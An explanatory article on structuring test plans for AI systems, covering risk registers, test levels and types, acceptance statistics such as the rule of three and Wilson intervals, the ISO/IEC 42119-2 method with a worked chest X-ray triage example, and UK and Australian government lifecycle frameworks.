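# How test approaches for AI systems are structured: system descriptions, risk registers, test types and lifecycle phases

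## What a test approach for an AI system contains

A test approach is a plan for testing an AI system, based on a description of the system and the ways it could do harm. Software engineers wrote similar plans long before machine learning. Standards bodies, government departments, medical regulators, carmakers, armed forces and AI companies now write them for systems ranging from X-ray classifiers to general-purpose language models. Names and layouts vary, but the plans usually have five parts: a system description, a risk register, a choice of tests for each risk, a schedule across the phases of the system's life, and a set of test cases with acceptance criteria, which define in advance what counts as a pass.

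### How the five parts depend on one another

Suppose a hospital wants to install a program that flags signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays.

The system description covers components, purpose, users, operating conditions, versions and limits. For the hospital, that means the trained model and its version number, the software that delivers images to the model and sends out its alerts, the makes of X-ray machine, the restriction to adults, and the radiologist who reads every image afterwards. The radiologist is easy to leave out, but doing so would distort everything that builds on the description, because a pneumonia the program misses may delay treatment by only an hour if a radiologist reads the image, while the patient may otherwise go home untreated.

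The team uses the description to write a risk register, a maintained list that gives each risk's cause, harm, rating, owner, treatment and status. One entry might be that the program misses pneumonia on images from portable machines because the training data contained few of them. The team will not write that entry if the description omits portable machines. Large organisations keep many such registers. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends using them as input to a single risk profile for the whole enterprise, so that senior leaders also oversee the risks.

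Each risk then needs tests, and the team chooses a type and a level for each test. The test type is the quality being tested, such as accuracy, fairness, robustness or security. The test level is the part of the system being tested, which can be the data, the model, a component, the integrated system or the system in use. For the portable machines, the team could count portable images in the training data, measure the model's accuracy on a fresh set of them, and check that an alert from a portable machine reaches the radiologist's screen. Testing at the wrong level can make the result invalid. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing gives the example of an organisation that wants a secure system but tests only the security of the model. Its findings leave out the infrastructure, so they do not describe the security of the system.

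The lifecycle phase for each test depends partly on when the test is possible and partly on cost. Accuracy can't be measured until the model exists, and a shortage of portable images costs much less to fix before training than afterwards. The image count therefore belongs in data preparation, the accuracy test after training, the alert check before installation, and an ongoing comparison with radiologists' findings in live use.

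The lowest level of the plan is a set of test cases, each of which specifies starting conditions, an input, an expected result and a rule for pass or fail. The rule applies an acceptance criterion, a threshold that the team sets before seeing any results, because a team that picks the threshold afterwards can make almost any result pass. The UK public sector's testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, lists target values for error rates and response times among the outputs of planning, alongside the risk register.

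Test results can also change earlier parts of the plan. If the program fails on portable images, the hospital can retrain it, narrow the description to fixed machines, or keep the description and record a higher residual risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards and testing, and a named person must accept or refuse it. The international ISO/IEC standard on AI testing sets out a formal procedure for deriving tests from risks.

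### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

These plans use four terms whose everyday meanings overlap. NIST treats "evaluation" as the broadest. It means determining, by a documented method, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. The method can be quantitative or qualitative, so interviewing radiologists about whether the alerts help them counts as evaluation.

Testing is one of many methods of evaluation. It determines measurable characteristics of a system by a specified, repeatable procedure. NIST's examples are counting how many inputs from a fixed dataset a system answers correctly, and sending it many queries at once to see how it performs under load.

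Verification is an evaluation of whether a system meets its specification, and validation is an evaluation of whether it meets the requirements of its intended use. NIST points out that validation takes knowledge of the user and the setting that verification does not. For example, if the specification requires 90% detection on images from fixed machines and the program achieves it, the program passes verification but may still fail validation because most of the emergency ward's images come from portable machines.

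British usage of "testing" and "evaluation" differs from NIST's. *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a post from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), uses "testing" for checks on the whole system, including infrastructure and interfaces, and "evaluation" for checks on the AI model inside it. An "evaluation" in a British report may therefore cover less than one in NIST's sense, so readers comparing documents from the two countries have to check which part of the system the evaluators examined.

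NIST's definitions remain provisional. The agency released the outline on 29 July 2025 and took comments for the first full draft until 12 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). It planned to write that draft, revise it with public input and then offer it to the US committee that feeds into ISO and IEC. The project's page, last updated on 30 July 2026, still listed only a "draft outline". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) announced the project's first draft on 31 July, but that draft concerns public documentation of AI. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, describes staff as still turning the outlines into concrete text. No full draft of the testing standard seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

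NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a separate document that appeared in August, introduces a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. The request for comments on it begins with the definitions of these same four words, so the wording may still change. The definitions of verification and validation are probably the most stable, since NIST took both from ISO 9000, the long-established standard on quality management.

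### Why AI strains ordinary software testing

In *AI Red Teaming*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argues that AI testing must be part of software testing, which has more than four decades of practice in making software safer, and warns AI evaluation specialists against reinventing it. This seems right about the structure of the plan, since none of the five parts is specific to AI, but difficulties arise when someone has to fill them in.

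#### No answer to compare with

A test oracle is whatever tells a tester whether an output is correct. A tester of payroll software, for example, knows what tax a given salary should produce and compares the output with it. For much of AI, no good oracle exists. Two radiologists may disagree about an image, and a summary of a letter has no single right wording. *Prioritization of Metamorphic Relations to reduce the cost of testing* (2022) describes such programs as "non-testable" because a machine-learning model produces its output by prediction, so the tester has no expected output to compare it with. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) cites an argument that the end user is the only possible oracle.

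Testers can solve part of the problem with what *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) calls partial oracles, which check some outputs automatically without a full specification. In differential testing, the tester runs two programs built for the same job on the same input and investigates where their outputs differ. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, or none, and checks whether the output matches that expectation. *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (2023) describes how Zhang and colleagues generated driving scenes in various weather conditions and checked whether an autonomous driving system's outputs stayed consistent. If the steering angle jumps when rain appears on the same road, the tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing the correct angle.

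*Prioritization of Metamorphic Relations to reduce the cost of testing* reports that Murphy and colleagues defined six metamorphic relations and used them to find bugs in three machine-learning tools. But metamorphic testing cannot show that an output is correct, as *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) states. For example, a self-driving car that steers into the same ditch in sun and in rain would pass a test that checks only whether its steering stays the same.

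#### Different results from the same test

A language model normally picks each word by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same input can lead to different outputs. The variation is greater for AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, because an early difference can change all the steps that follow. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents doing professional work in business software, reset the software to an identical state before each run, but the scores for three runs of one task still ranged from 0.000 to 0.679. On an expense-reimbursement task, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

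Results vary most between runs on single tasks. Averaging over a benchmark reduces this variation but does not remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs from three models and found that a benchmark score based on one attempt per task moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers used. Standard deviations still exceeded 1.5 points when the temperature, which controls randomness in sampling, was set to zero. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task specifications, tool errors and delays in the environment as sources of variation besides sampling.

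An acceptance criterion for such a system has to specify the number of runs and how to combine their results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that scores differed by up to 24.9 points depending on whether a task counted as solved when any of several attempts succeeded or only when all of them did. For a risk of harm, the stricter count is usually the relevant one, because a user could get any of the runs, including one that fails.

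#### Training data, inseparable parts and ageing results

An AI model's behaviour comes from its training data, so its failures are harder to trace than those of payroll software, where an engineer can look for the faulty line of code. NIST notes that the training data may be partly unavailable or too extensive to review. The examples in it can also interact in ways that are hard to reason about, so small changes can have large effects. The Australian government's guidance, *Evaluate*, concludes that AI systems need more thorough regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change to catch anything the change broke.

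NIST gives several reasons why testing each unit and then the connections between units, as software testers also like to do, works badly for AI. A model's behaviour is hard to predict, and so are its effects on the software built on top of it. Components influence one another in many directions, and people interact with the finished system in ways that no component test reproduces. Knowledge is also split between the developer, who understands the model but may never see how a reseller's customers use it, and those customers, who know the setting but cannot see inside the model.

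In its response to the outline, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by AI companies, argued that models and systems need separate treatment, because a deployed system usually adds safeguards and so behaves differently from the bare model. It also argued that general-purpose models are harder to test because nobody can list in advance everything they might be able to do. A pneumonia classifier, by contrast, has tightly bounded inputs and outputs and well-understood risks, so writing its test requirements is fairly straightforward. For a general-purpose model, the difficulty begins with the system description and affects every later part of the five.

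Finally, test results go out of date. When hospitals buy new machines or a new virus changes what pneumonia looks like, the images in live use start to differ from those in the training data. This is called drift, and it can make a model perform worse even though the model hasn't changed. Some systems also keep learning in use, and *Evaluate* warns that their behaviour can change without a formal update or new version number to prompt a retest. A test report for such a system needs a date, and the test plan needs a rule for when to test again.

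### The statistics behind a pass

NIST concludes more broadly that AI evaluators will often have to rely on probabilistic findings. A little arithmetic is enough to interpret most of them.

Suppose the hospital tries its program on 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them from patients who have pneumonia. A confusion matrix sorts the results into four cells:

| | Program raises a flag | Program raises no flag |
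| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient has pneumonia | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) |
| Patient does not | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. A program that flags 90 of 100 sick patients and 45 of 900 healthy ones has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Its overall accuracy is 94.5%, but accuracy is much less informative, since a program that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate on the same patients. Most classifiers produce a score and flag everything above a cut-off, so a developer can raise sensitivity at the expense of specificity by lowering the cut-off. An acceptance criterion that names only one of the two is therefore easy to meet and nearly useless.

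The chance that a flagged patient is sick depends on how common the disease is, so neither figure gives it. In the trial, two-thirds of the flags (90 of 135) were right. In a population where 1% have pneumonia, the same program would flag 90 sick people and 495 healthy ones in every 10,000, so 15% of its flags would be right.

The 90% is an estimate from 100 sick patients, and another 100 would give a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a proportion p measured on n cases, a common approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The 900 healthy patients don't count toward n, so with p = 0.9 and n = 100 the interval is 84% to 96%.

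Whether a program meets an acceptance criterion can depend on which figure the criterion applies to. If the criterion is "sensitivity of at least 85%", the program passes on the measured value but fails on the lower end of the interval. With 360 detections among 400 sick patients, the measured value would still be 90%, but the interval would start at 87% and the program would pass either way. Comparisons between groups need even more data. The UK framework gives the example of a false negative rate (the share of true cases that a model misses) of 5% for one group and 9% for another. With 100 true cases in each group, the interval for that four-point gap runs from about −3 to +11 points, so the test could not tell an unfair model from a fair one.

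#### The rule of three

The approximation breaks down when there are no failures, which is the result safety testers most hope for. In that case p is zero and the formula gives an interval of zero width, so the system looks perfect after any number of trials, even five.

A better argument starts from the failure rate that would make a clean record surprising. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

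(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean trials the bound is 3/300, or 1%, so the results support a claim of "below 1%" but nothing stronger. A system that fails once in 200 uses would still pass all 300 trials about 22% of the time. Supporting "below one in a thousand" requires 3,000 clean trials, and "below one in a million" requires three million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so supporting "below 1%" would then require roughly 475 trials.

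Medical researchers have used the rule since at least the 1970s to interpret drug trials in which nobody suffered a given side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a general formula for other confidence levels; at 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the hospital's 300 clean trials used portable machines, the bound for those machines is 10%, compared with 1% for all 300 trials.

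All of this assumes that the tester would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers of a trial with zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were. For AI systems, this is the oracle problem again. If the oracle catches only half of all failures, the bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n.

It also assumes independent trials. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions are much closer to ten independent trials than to three hundred, and repeated runs of one agent task show how much the agent's results vary on that task but little about other tasks. Some statistical models can account for this grouping. The trade news site ExecutiveGov describes a NIST publication on one such family, generalized linear mixed models, which can quantify uncertainty more precisely when the analyst specifies them correctly.

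The assumption most often in doubt is that the trials resemble real use. The 3/n bound holds for the population the testers drew their cases from, and it applies to patients, drivers or benefit claimants only as far as those cases match what the system will encounter in use. *Statement 26* of Australia's standard calls for teams to record how much real-world testing they did and why they chose those cases. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail, so the cases differ from ordinary use by design. A run of 300 failed attacks shows how well the system held against those attackers, but the rule of three cannot convert that result into a failure rate for ordinary use.

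## The ISO/IEC method: from a listed risk to a test

*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (TS 42119-2) sets out the formal procedure for deriving tests from risks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in November 2025 as a Technical Specification, one grade below a full International Standard. Most of the method comes from the older 29119 series, which covers testing for software of any kind and which the two bodies publish with the engineers' association IEEE. TS 42119-2 explains how to apply that series to AI.

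Anyone who claims to follow TS 42119-2 must run tests using the processes in 29119-2 and document them as 29119-3 requires. Another part, 29119-4, lists techniques for designing tests. ISO/IEC 20246 covers reviews, in which people examine a document or dataset without running anything.

ISO/IEC sells the 34-page text for 159 Swiss francs. The first 14 pages are free and explain how to get from a risk to a test level. They give little more than contents-list headings for the specialist test types, design techniques and coverage measures. Fuller public descriptions are available in an earlier ISO/IEC report and in articles by testers.

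### A series still in progress

That earlier report, ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020), is a guide for testers new to AI and sets no requirements. It identifies the lack of a test oracle as the main challenge in testing AI, and it explains at length what machine learning is and why it behaves oddly. TS 42119-2 instead starts from risk, treating an AI system as software with some additional risks that call for additional tests.

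Three further parts of the 42119 series were still unfinished when last checked, although the introduction to TS 42119-2 describes them in the present tense. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a property holds, along with simulation and evaluation. It treats evaluation as a complement to testing, whereas NIST counts testing as one kind of evaluation. ISO/IEC held a vote on a final draft from 18 July to 12 September 2025 and sent it back to the committee in October. A second final draft reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026, and in August the US standards store still listed it as the latest version.

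ISO/IEC added *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, on red teaming, to its work programme on 15 April 2025. It is meant to cover routes of attack, how to plan an exercise and how to report findings. In August 2026 the German standards body still listed it as an approved ISO/IEC work item, a stage that comes before any draft goes to a vote.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, which covers systems that generate text from prompts, is at the same formal stage, though a working group has prepared a draft. Singapore proposed it, and the responsible committee planned to discuss it there in April 2026, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Part 8 builds on Part 7, the red-teaming text, so a delay to Part 7 could also delay Part 8. For now, a team testing a chatbot can take its general method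 from ISO/IEC but needs other sources for how to attack the chatbot or grade its answers.

### From a risk to a choice of test

The 29119 series is built on risk-based testing, in which testers use risks to decide what to test and how thoroughly. The older practice was to check each customer requirement. In *Risk-Based Testing for AI*, Stuart Reid, who convenes the working group behind the series, argues that this practice misses requirements nobody wrote down and gives a self-driving car's entertainment system as much attention as its pedestrian avoidance. According to ISO/IEC, testers don't have to choose between risks and requirements, because failing to meet stakeholders' requirements is itself a major risk on most projects.

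A team following TS 42119-2 looks for risks in the system's functions, in the technology around it and in checklists of quality characteristics. It then assigns each risk to the part of the system where the risk arises:

- the development and operating processes, including human oversight
- the AI's functions, such as decisions and reasoning
- the model
- the data for training, validating and testing it
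- the inputs it receives in use
- the outputs it passes to a wider system

This sorting helps the team choose a level and a type of test. For instance, the team can find unrepresentative training images by examining the dataset before any model exists. An output that another program misreads will show up only when the team runs the two programs together.

The team next estimates how likely each risk is and how bad the consequences would be, ranks the risks and decides on treatments. These steps cover stages TP3 and TP4 of test planning in 29119-2. In stage TP5, the team designs the test strategy, which is the 29119 term for the whole set of choices. ISO/IEC uses "test approach" more narrowly, for a single choice within the strategy, such as a test level, a test type, a design technique, a form of review or a general practice like continuous testing of a system whose behaviour can change in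 production.

Testing is not the right treatment for every risk. ISO/IEC's example is a shortage of trained program designers, which testing would not fix. A team can also accept a risk, transfer it to someone else or prepare a contingency plan. A treatment for one risk can make another worse. For example, if a hospital lowers a program's cut-off to miss fewer sick patients, it will also get more false alarms.

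### Levels, types and techniques

Ordinary software goes through unit, integration, system and acceptance testing, roughly in order of the size of what is being tested. TS 42119-2 adds two levels between unit and integration testing. Data quality testing examines the data that will be used to produce the model, and model testing checks whether the trained model performs acceptably for its intended use. Unit tests still apply to the code beneath the model. If a system has several models, each one needs both extra levels. The team should repeat the original model tests periodically once the system is live.

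A test type can recur at several levels, since a team can measure response time for one module and again for the whole system. TS 42119-2 separates the types that suit any software from the specialist ones:

| Group | What the tests examine | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common types | The system as a piece of software | Functional, accessibility, compatibility, installability and recovery testing |
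| Specialist data quality types | Datasets, labels and features (the measured properties a model uses) | Representativeness, provenance, outlier and label correctness testing |
| Specialist model types | The trained model | Performance metric, overfitting, bias, drift and adversarial testing |

Most of the specialist examples come from lists that Reid drew up before TS 42119-2 appeared, so the published names may differ. He listed what can go wrong in machine learning and found a test for each item. For example, label correctness testing checks for wrongly labelled data, and provenance testing checks for data from untrustworthy sources. An overfitted model has learned its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones, so a tester compares its results on training and new examples.

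That comparison needs data the developers have not used. ISO/IEC keeps test data separate from training data and from "validation data", which developers use to choose between candidate models. Despite its name, validation data is unrelated to validation in the sense of checking that a system serves its intended use.

Testers use a test design technique to turn a chosen test type into specific test cases. In equivalence partitioning, they divide the possible inputs into classes that the system should treat alike and test each class. Coverage is then the share of classes with at least one test. If chest X-rays differ by scanner (two kinds), patient position (three) and age band (three), there are 18 classes, and tests in 12 of them give 67% coverage. Pairwise testing needs fewer tests because it requires only that every pair of values from different characteristics appear together in at least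 one test, which takes nine cases here.

Equivalence partitioning can be used to test AI models, but one test case per class is not enough. In payroll software, one salary can stand for all the others in its tax band because the same lines of code handle them. With an image model, one correct answer on a portable-scanner image is little evidence that the next will be correct. For a model, it works better to sample a set number of cases from each class, with enough in each to estimate an error rate.

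The 2020 report lists several measures of coverage inside a neural network, including neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that at least one test input activates. A unit can be active while the output is wrong, so full neuron coverage is weak evidence that a model works. Reid considers the immaturity of these measures one of the risks to a testing project.

### How a score sets the depth of testing

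Reid separates product risks from project risks. Product risks tend to affect the people who use the finished system, such as when a car window doesn't respond properly to hitting a child's head. Project risks threaten the schedule, the budget or the testing itself. His examples for machine learning include testers who don't know how to test probabilistic systems, and performance measures too poorly defined to serve as acceptance criteria. Project risks belong in the planning too, because they limit which product risks the team can test.

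In principle, a risk's score is its likelihood multiplied by the loss, so a 50% chance of losing $100,000 scores $50,000. But Reid writes that businesses can rarely put a figure on the loss and that nobody can give a precise probability that a piece of software will fail. Teams therefore rate likelihood and impact as low, medium or high. If these ratings are given values of 1, 2 and 3, multiplying likelihood by impact gives a score between 1 and 9.

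Teams use the score to decide how much testing each risk gets relative to the others. They test high-scoring risks early, in case time runs out, and put more effort into them, sometimes using specialist techniques. Many teams also set a threshold score and leave anything below it untested. A risk in a feature that is in constant use may deserve a higher score than one in a feature that people use once a day. A risk that scores 9 does not need nine times the testing of one that scores 1, because the ratio depends on the rating scale. If the team rated impact from 1 to 5 instead, the same two risks would score 15 and 1.

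Scores should also change as results come in. A passed test lowers the perceived likelihood of failure, though usually not the impact. The team keeps testing until the score drops below its threshold. A failed test turns the risk into an issue that someone has to deal with. Because defects tend to cluster, Reid would then raise the scores of neighbouring parts of the system and test them more.

None of this determines how many cases a team should run on a model. A high score justifies a large sample, but the team has to calculate its size from the statistics of the acceptance criterion.

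### Testing without an oracle

Sampling relies on someone knowing the right answer for every case. Three techniques let testers find faults when labels are scarce or the right answer is disputed.

Metamorphic testing, which checks how the output responds to a known change in the input, also eases the supply of test cases, according to TMAP's *Test Design for Intelligent Machines*, a guide from a long-established testing method. Every existing input can generate more. Suppose a program gives each X-ray x an urgency score s(x), and T is some change to the image. Slightly brightening an image should leave its urgency almost unchanged:

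|s(T(x)) − s(x)| ≤ 0.02

Other changes should move the score in a known direction. If T adds a simulated collapsed lung to a normal image, s(T(x)) should be higher than s(x). A third relation is that adding another patient's image to the reading list should never swap the order of two images already on it. The tester can check all of these relations on thousands of images that no radiologist has labelled.

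Defining the relations requires expert knowledge. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side of the body. That is a real but rare condition, so a changed score might be reasonable. The tolerance of 0.02 is also a judgement. If it is too tight, the tester will investigate harmless variations, and if it is too loose, the tester will miss real faults.

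Back-to-back testing, also called differential testing, compares two systems on the same inputs. According to ISO/IEC, the second system can be an existing one, one built by an independent team or one written in a different programming language. For example, a hospital could run its old and new programs on 10,000 unlabelled images. If they disagree on 300, radiologists would read those 300. This would miss any images among the other 9,700 where both programs make the same mistake, which is more likely if their developers trained them on the same public images. Reading a random sample of the 9,700 would give some idea of how often that happens.

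Adversarial testing, as ISO/IEC defined it in 2020, starts from an input the model handles correctly and looks for a small change that produces a confident wrong answer. The tester needs no new label, because a change to a scan that is too faint for a radiologist to notice doesn't change the correct diagnosis. In this sense, adversarial testing is a metamorphic test that also searches for the worst case. TMAP uses the term more broadly, for any input crafted to provoke failures, bias or policy breaches in generative AI. To recognise an insulting or dangerous answer, a tester may need only a list of things the system must never produce.

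### A worked example: ordering chest X-rays by urgency

The example risk assessment in TS 42119-2 is an annex in the paid part of the document, but an invented hospital tool can illustrate the same steps.

The tool gives each new chest X-ray an urgency score between 0 and 1 and sorts the radiologists' reading list by it. It also marks images that score above 0.60 as "urgent". The system consists of version 2.1 of the model, the reading-list software, and the connections to two fixed X-ray rooms and six portable scanners, which staff wheel to patients too ill to move. The hospital uses it for adults only. Radiologists still read every image, so the main danger is delay. They used to read images in order of arrival, but now a sick patient with a low score can wait behind people who came in later.

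| What could go wrong, and why | Harm | Likelihood × impact | Test type | Level | Phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool misses collapsed lungs on portable images, which were rare in training | Late treatment, possibly death | 3 × 3 = 9 | Model performance | Model | After training |
| Training labels are wrong because software extracted them from old reports | Model learns to overlook some findings | 2 × 3 = 6 | Label correctness | Data | Data preparation |
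| Tool scores patients over 80 too low, because most training images show younger people | Longer waits for sick older patients | 2 × 3 = 6 | Model bias | Model | After training |
| Results worsen when the hospital buys new scanners | Late treatment | 2 × 3 = 6 | Drift | Model, repeated in use | Live use |
| Radiologists start ignoring "urgent" marks after too many false alarms | Marks stop saving time | 2 × 2 = 4 | Usability | Acceptance | Pilot |
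| "Urgent" mark gets lost between the model and the reading list | Urgent image waits its turn | 1 × 3 = 3 | Functional | Integration | Before installation |

A full register would also give each entry an owner and a status. The head of radiology might own the risk of missed lungs and the IT manager the risk of lost marks, and every entry would stay open until results arrive. A real tool would also have to satisfy the rules for medical devices.

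Testers look for each fault at the level where it would show. They can find missed lungs by running the model alone, but a lost mark appears only when the model and the reading list are connected. Testing whether radiologists ignore the marks has to wait until radiologists use the system in their normal work. Testers check the labels first because correcting them after training would mean training the model again.

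#### One test case in full

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Risk | Missed collapsed lungs on portable images |
| Starting conditions | Model 2.1 with the cut-off at 0.60; no patient in the test appears in the training or validation data |
| Input | 300 portable-scanner images from 300 different adults, each with a collapsed lung confirmed by CT scan |
| Expected result | An "urgent" mark on every image |
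| Pass rule | The lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity is at least 0.90 |

The CT scans serve as the oracle. Labels from ordinary X-ray reports would be cheaper, but they would omit any collapsed lung that the radiologist overlooked. ISO/IEC's definition of "ground truth" includes the caution that a label need not match the real-world value. However, doctors order CT for only some patients, so the 300 may have larger or more complicated collapses than the wards usually see. The hospital should compare the two groups before relying on the result.

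The simple formula for a confidence interval becomes unreliable when the measured proportion p is close to 1, which is where a good tool should be. The Wilson interval uses the same idea with one change. It contains every possible true sensitivity that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, with the standard error calculated from the possible true value instead of the measured value. Solving for the lower end gives

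(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. If the tool misses 19 of the 300, p is 281/300, or 0.9367, and the lower end is

(0.9367 + 0.0064 − 0.0283) / 1.0128 = 0.903

With 20 misses it is 0.899, and the tool fails. The pass rule therefore allows 19 misses. The simple formula would have allowed 21, so the test case has to specify both the formula and the threshold in advance.

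A tool with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would pass this test only about 2% of the time, while one with a true sensitivity of 95% would pass about 88% of the time. If the hospital had collected only 100 images, the same rule would allow four misses, and the 95% tool would fail more often than it passed. The extra 200 images therefore mainly reduce the chance that the hospital rejects a good tool. Even with 300 images, a tool with a true sensitivity of 93% would fail roughly six times in ten, although it is better than the hospital requires.

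The hospital's doctors have to set the 0.90 figure by judging how many late diagnoses they can tolerate, because a standard that covers every kind of AI system can't specify it.

The test also needs to be paired with a test for false alarms, because a tool that marked every image "urgent" would pass with no misses. This second test could use 600 portable images with no urgent finding and require the upper end of the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate to be at most 0.10, which allows up to 45 false alarms. The tool has to pass both tests at the same cut-off.

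If it does, the team can lower the likelihood rating for missed lungs from high to low. This reduces the risk score from 9 to 3, and the head of radiology decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If the tool misses 40, the team should also doubt how well it detects other urgent findings in portable images, since the shortage of training data probably affected those too.

### Can multiplied ratings put risks in the wrong order?

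The register's scores are less precise than they look because low, medium and high are ordinal ratings, which give an order but not the distance between steps. In the table, frequent false alarms score 4 and lost marks score 3. If the hospital had numbered its ratings 1, 3 and 10, on the view that a death is much more than three times as bad as a nuisance, false alarms would score 9 and lost marks 10, reversing the order even though both risks kept the same low, medium and high ratings.

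The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. For example, suppose "medium" covers likelihoods from 1% to 10% and losses from $10,000 to $100,000. A 9% chance of losing $90,000 is medium on both scales and scores 4. An 11% chance of losing $11,000 has a high likelihood and a medium loss, so it scores 6. Yet the first risk has an expected loss of $8,100, nearly seven times the second's $1,210. Cox also found that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when severe events tend to be the rare ones, as is often the case with safety risks.

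Reid defends informed guesses by arguing that risks normally differ so much that rough scores are good enough. That seems right for comparing a 9 with a 1, but it helps much less with risks in the middle of a register, such as the three tied on 6 in the hospital's. He also insists that scores are only relative, but that does not answer Cox's objection, which is to the relative order.

The damage depends on what the team does with the scores. If the scores only set the order of testing, and every serious risk is eventually tested, a wrong order does little harm. Using a threshold to decide which risks to test at all is more dangerous. Had the hospital tested nothing below 4, it would have skipped the check for lost marks, which takes an afternoon and guards against a delay that could kill someone. A simple fix is to test every high-impact risk, whatever its score. Reid notes that safety standards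 for particular industries already tie the rigour of testing to the level of risk. Where data on real frequencies and losses exist, the team can use them instead of the ratings.

### The petition against 29119

In 2014 the International Society for Software Testing, a group of professional testers, started a petition asking ISO to withdraw the published parts of 29119 and suspend work on the rest. The signers argued that the series did not reflect a consensus among testers. They also objected to the amount of documentation it required, which they expected to take time away from testing and reward people for filling in templates.

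Defenders replied that an organisation can tailor the series, leaving out what it does not need and recording why, and that 29119-3 includes short sample documents for fast-moving projects. This answers the criticism that the standard forces every team to write long plans. It answers the worry about incentives less well, because a buyer or auditor can check that a document exists much more easily than whether the testing was good. There seems to be no controlled comparison of whether teams that follow 29119 find more faults.

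TS 42119-2 extends the dispute to AI because it requires documentation under 29119-3. For the collapsed-lung test, that documentation is worth having. Without a written record of the model version, the cut-off, the source of the images and the interval formula, nobody could repeat the test after an update, and a team disappointed with its result could quietly switch to a formula that gives a more favourable one.

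The critics' case is stronger for generative AI. According to TMAP, exploratory testing, in which experts work from a short brief and follow up whatever looks odd, is more effective there than detailed test cases written in advance. ISO/IEC accepts exploratory testing, so a team can use it and still comply. However, TMAP also recommends running the same test many times and setting a minimum share of acceptable answers, which requires a written rule before the team starts.

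## Phases of testing in the British and Australian government frameworks

The ISO/IEC method starts with a list of risks and uses it to choose tests. The frameworks that the British and Australian governments published in 2025 instead organise testing by the phases of a system's life. Both cover almost any AI that a public body might build or buy, from a fixed set of eligibility rules to an agent that acts on its own.

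The British framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, comes from the Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of public-sector testers. Its author heads quality engineering at the Government Digital Service, and testers from the Home Office, the Department for Work and Pensions, NHS England and other bodies reviewed it. According to CDDO, it began with a workshop in March 2025, followed by a beta version that June. The community offers it as a baseline for departments to adapt, so each department decides how much of it to use.

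### From planning to monitoring

| Phase | What the team checks | What comes out | Decision it feeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning and design | Risks, likely impacts, legal duties | Risk register, impact assessment, performance targets | How deeply to test, and what will count as a pass |
| Data preparation | Completeness, balance and origin of the data | Data quality figures, a record of sources and known gaps | Whether to start training |
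| Model development | Accuracy on held-back data, overfitting, differences between groups | Validation scores, model description | Whether the candidate model goes forward or back for retraining |
| Validation and verification | The whole system, in realistic and adverse conditions | Scorecard, defect list, test report | Whether to recommend release |
| Operational readiness | Ways to override, stop and reverse the system | Override rate, shutdown time, share of decisions reversed | Whether staff could run the system safely |
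| Deployment | The full workflow in the live environment or an exact copy | Final test results, checklist, approval record | Whether to go live |
| Monitoring | Drift, speed, errors, incidents | Alerts, incident reports, audit results | Whether to retrain, retest or retire |

During planning, the team sets performance targets, which become the acceptance criteria for later phases. It also classifies the system's overall risk by its effect on legal rights and safety, the scale of use and the novelty of the technology.

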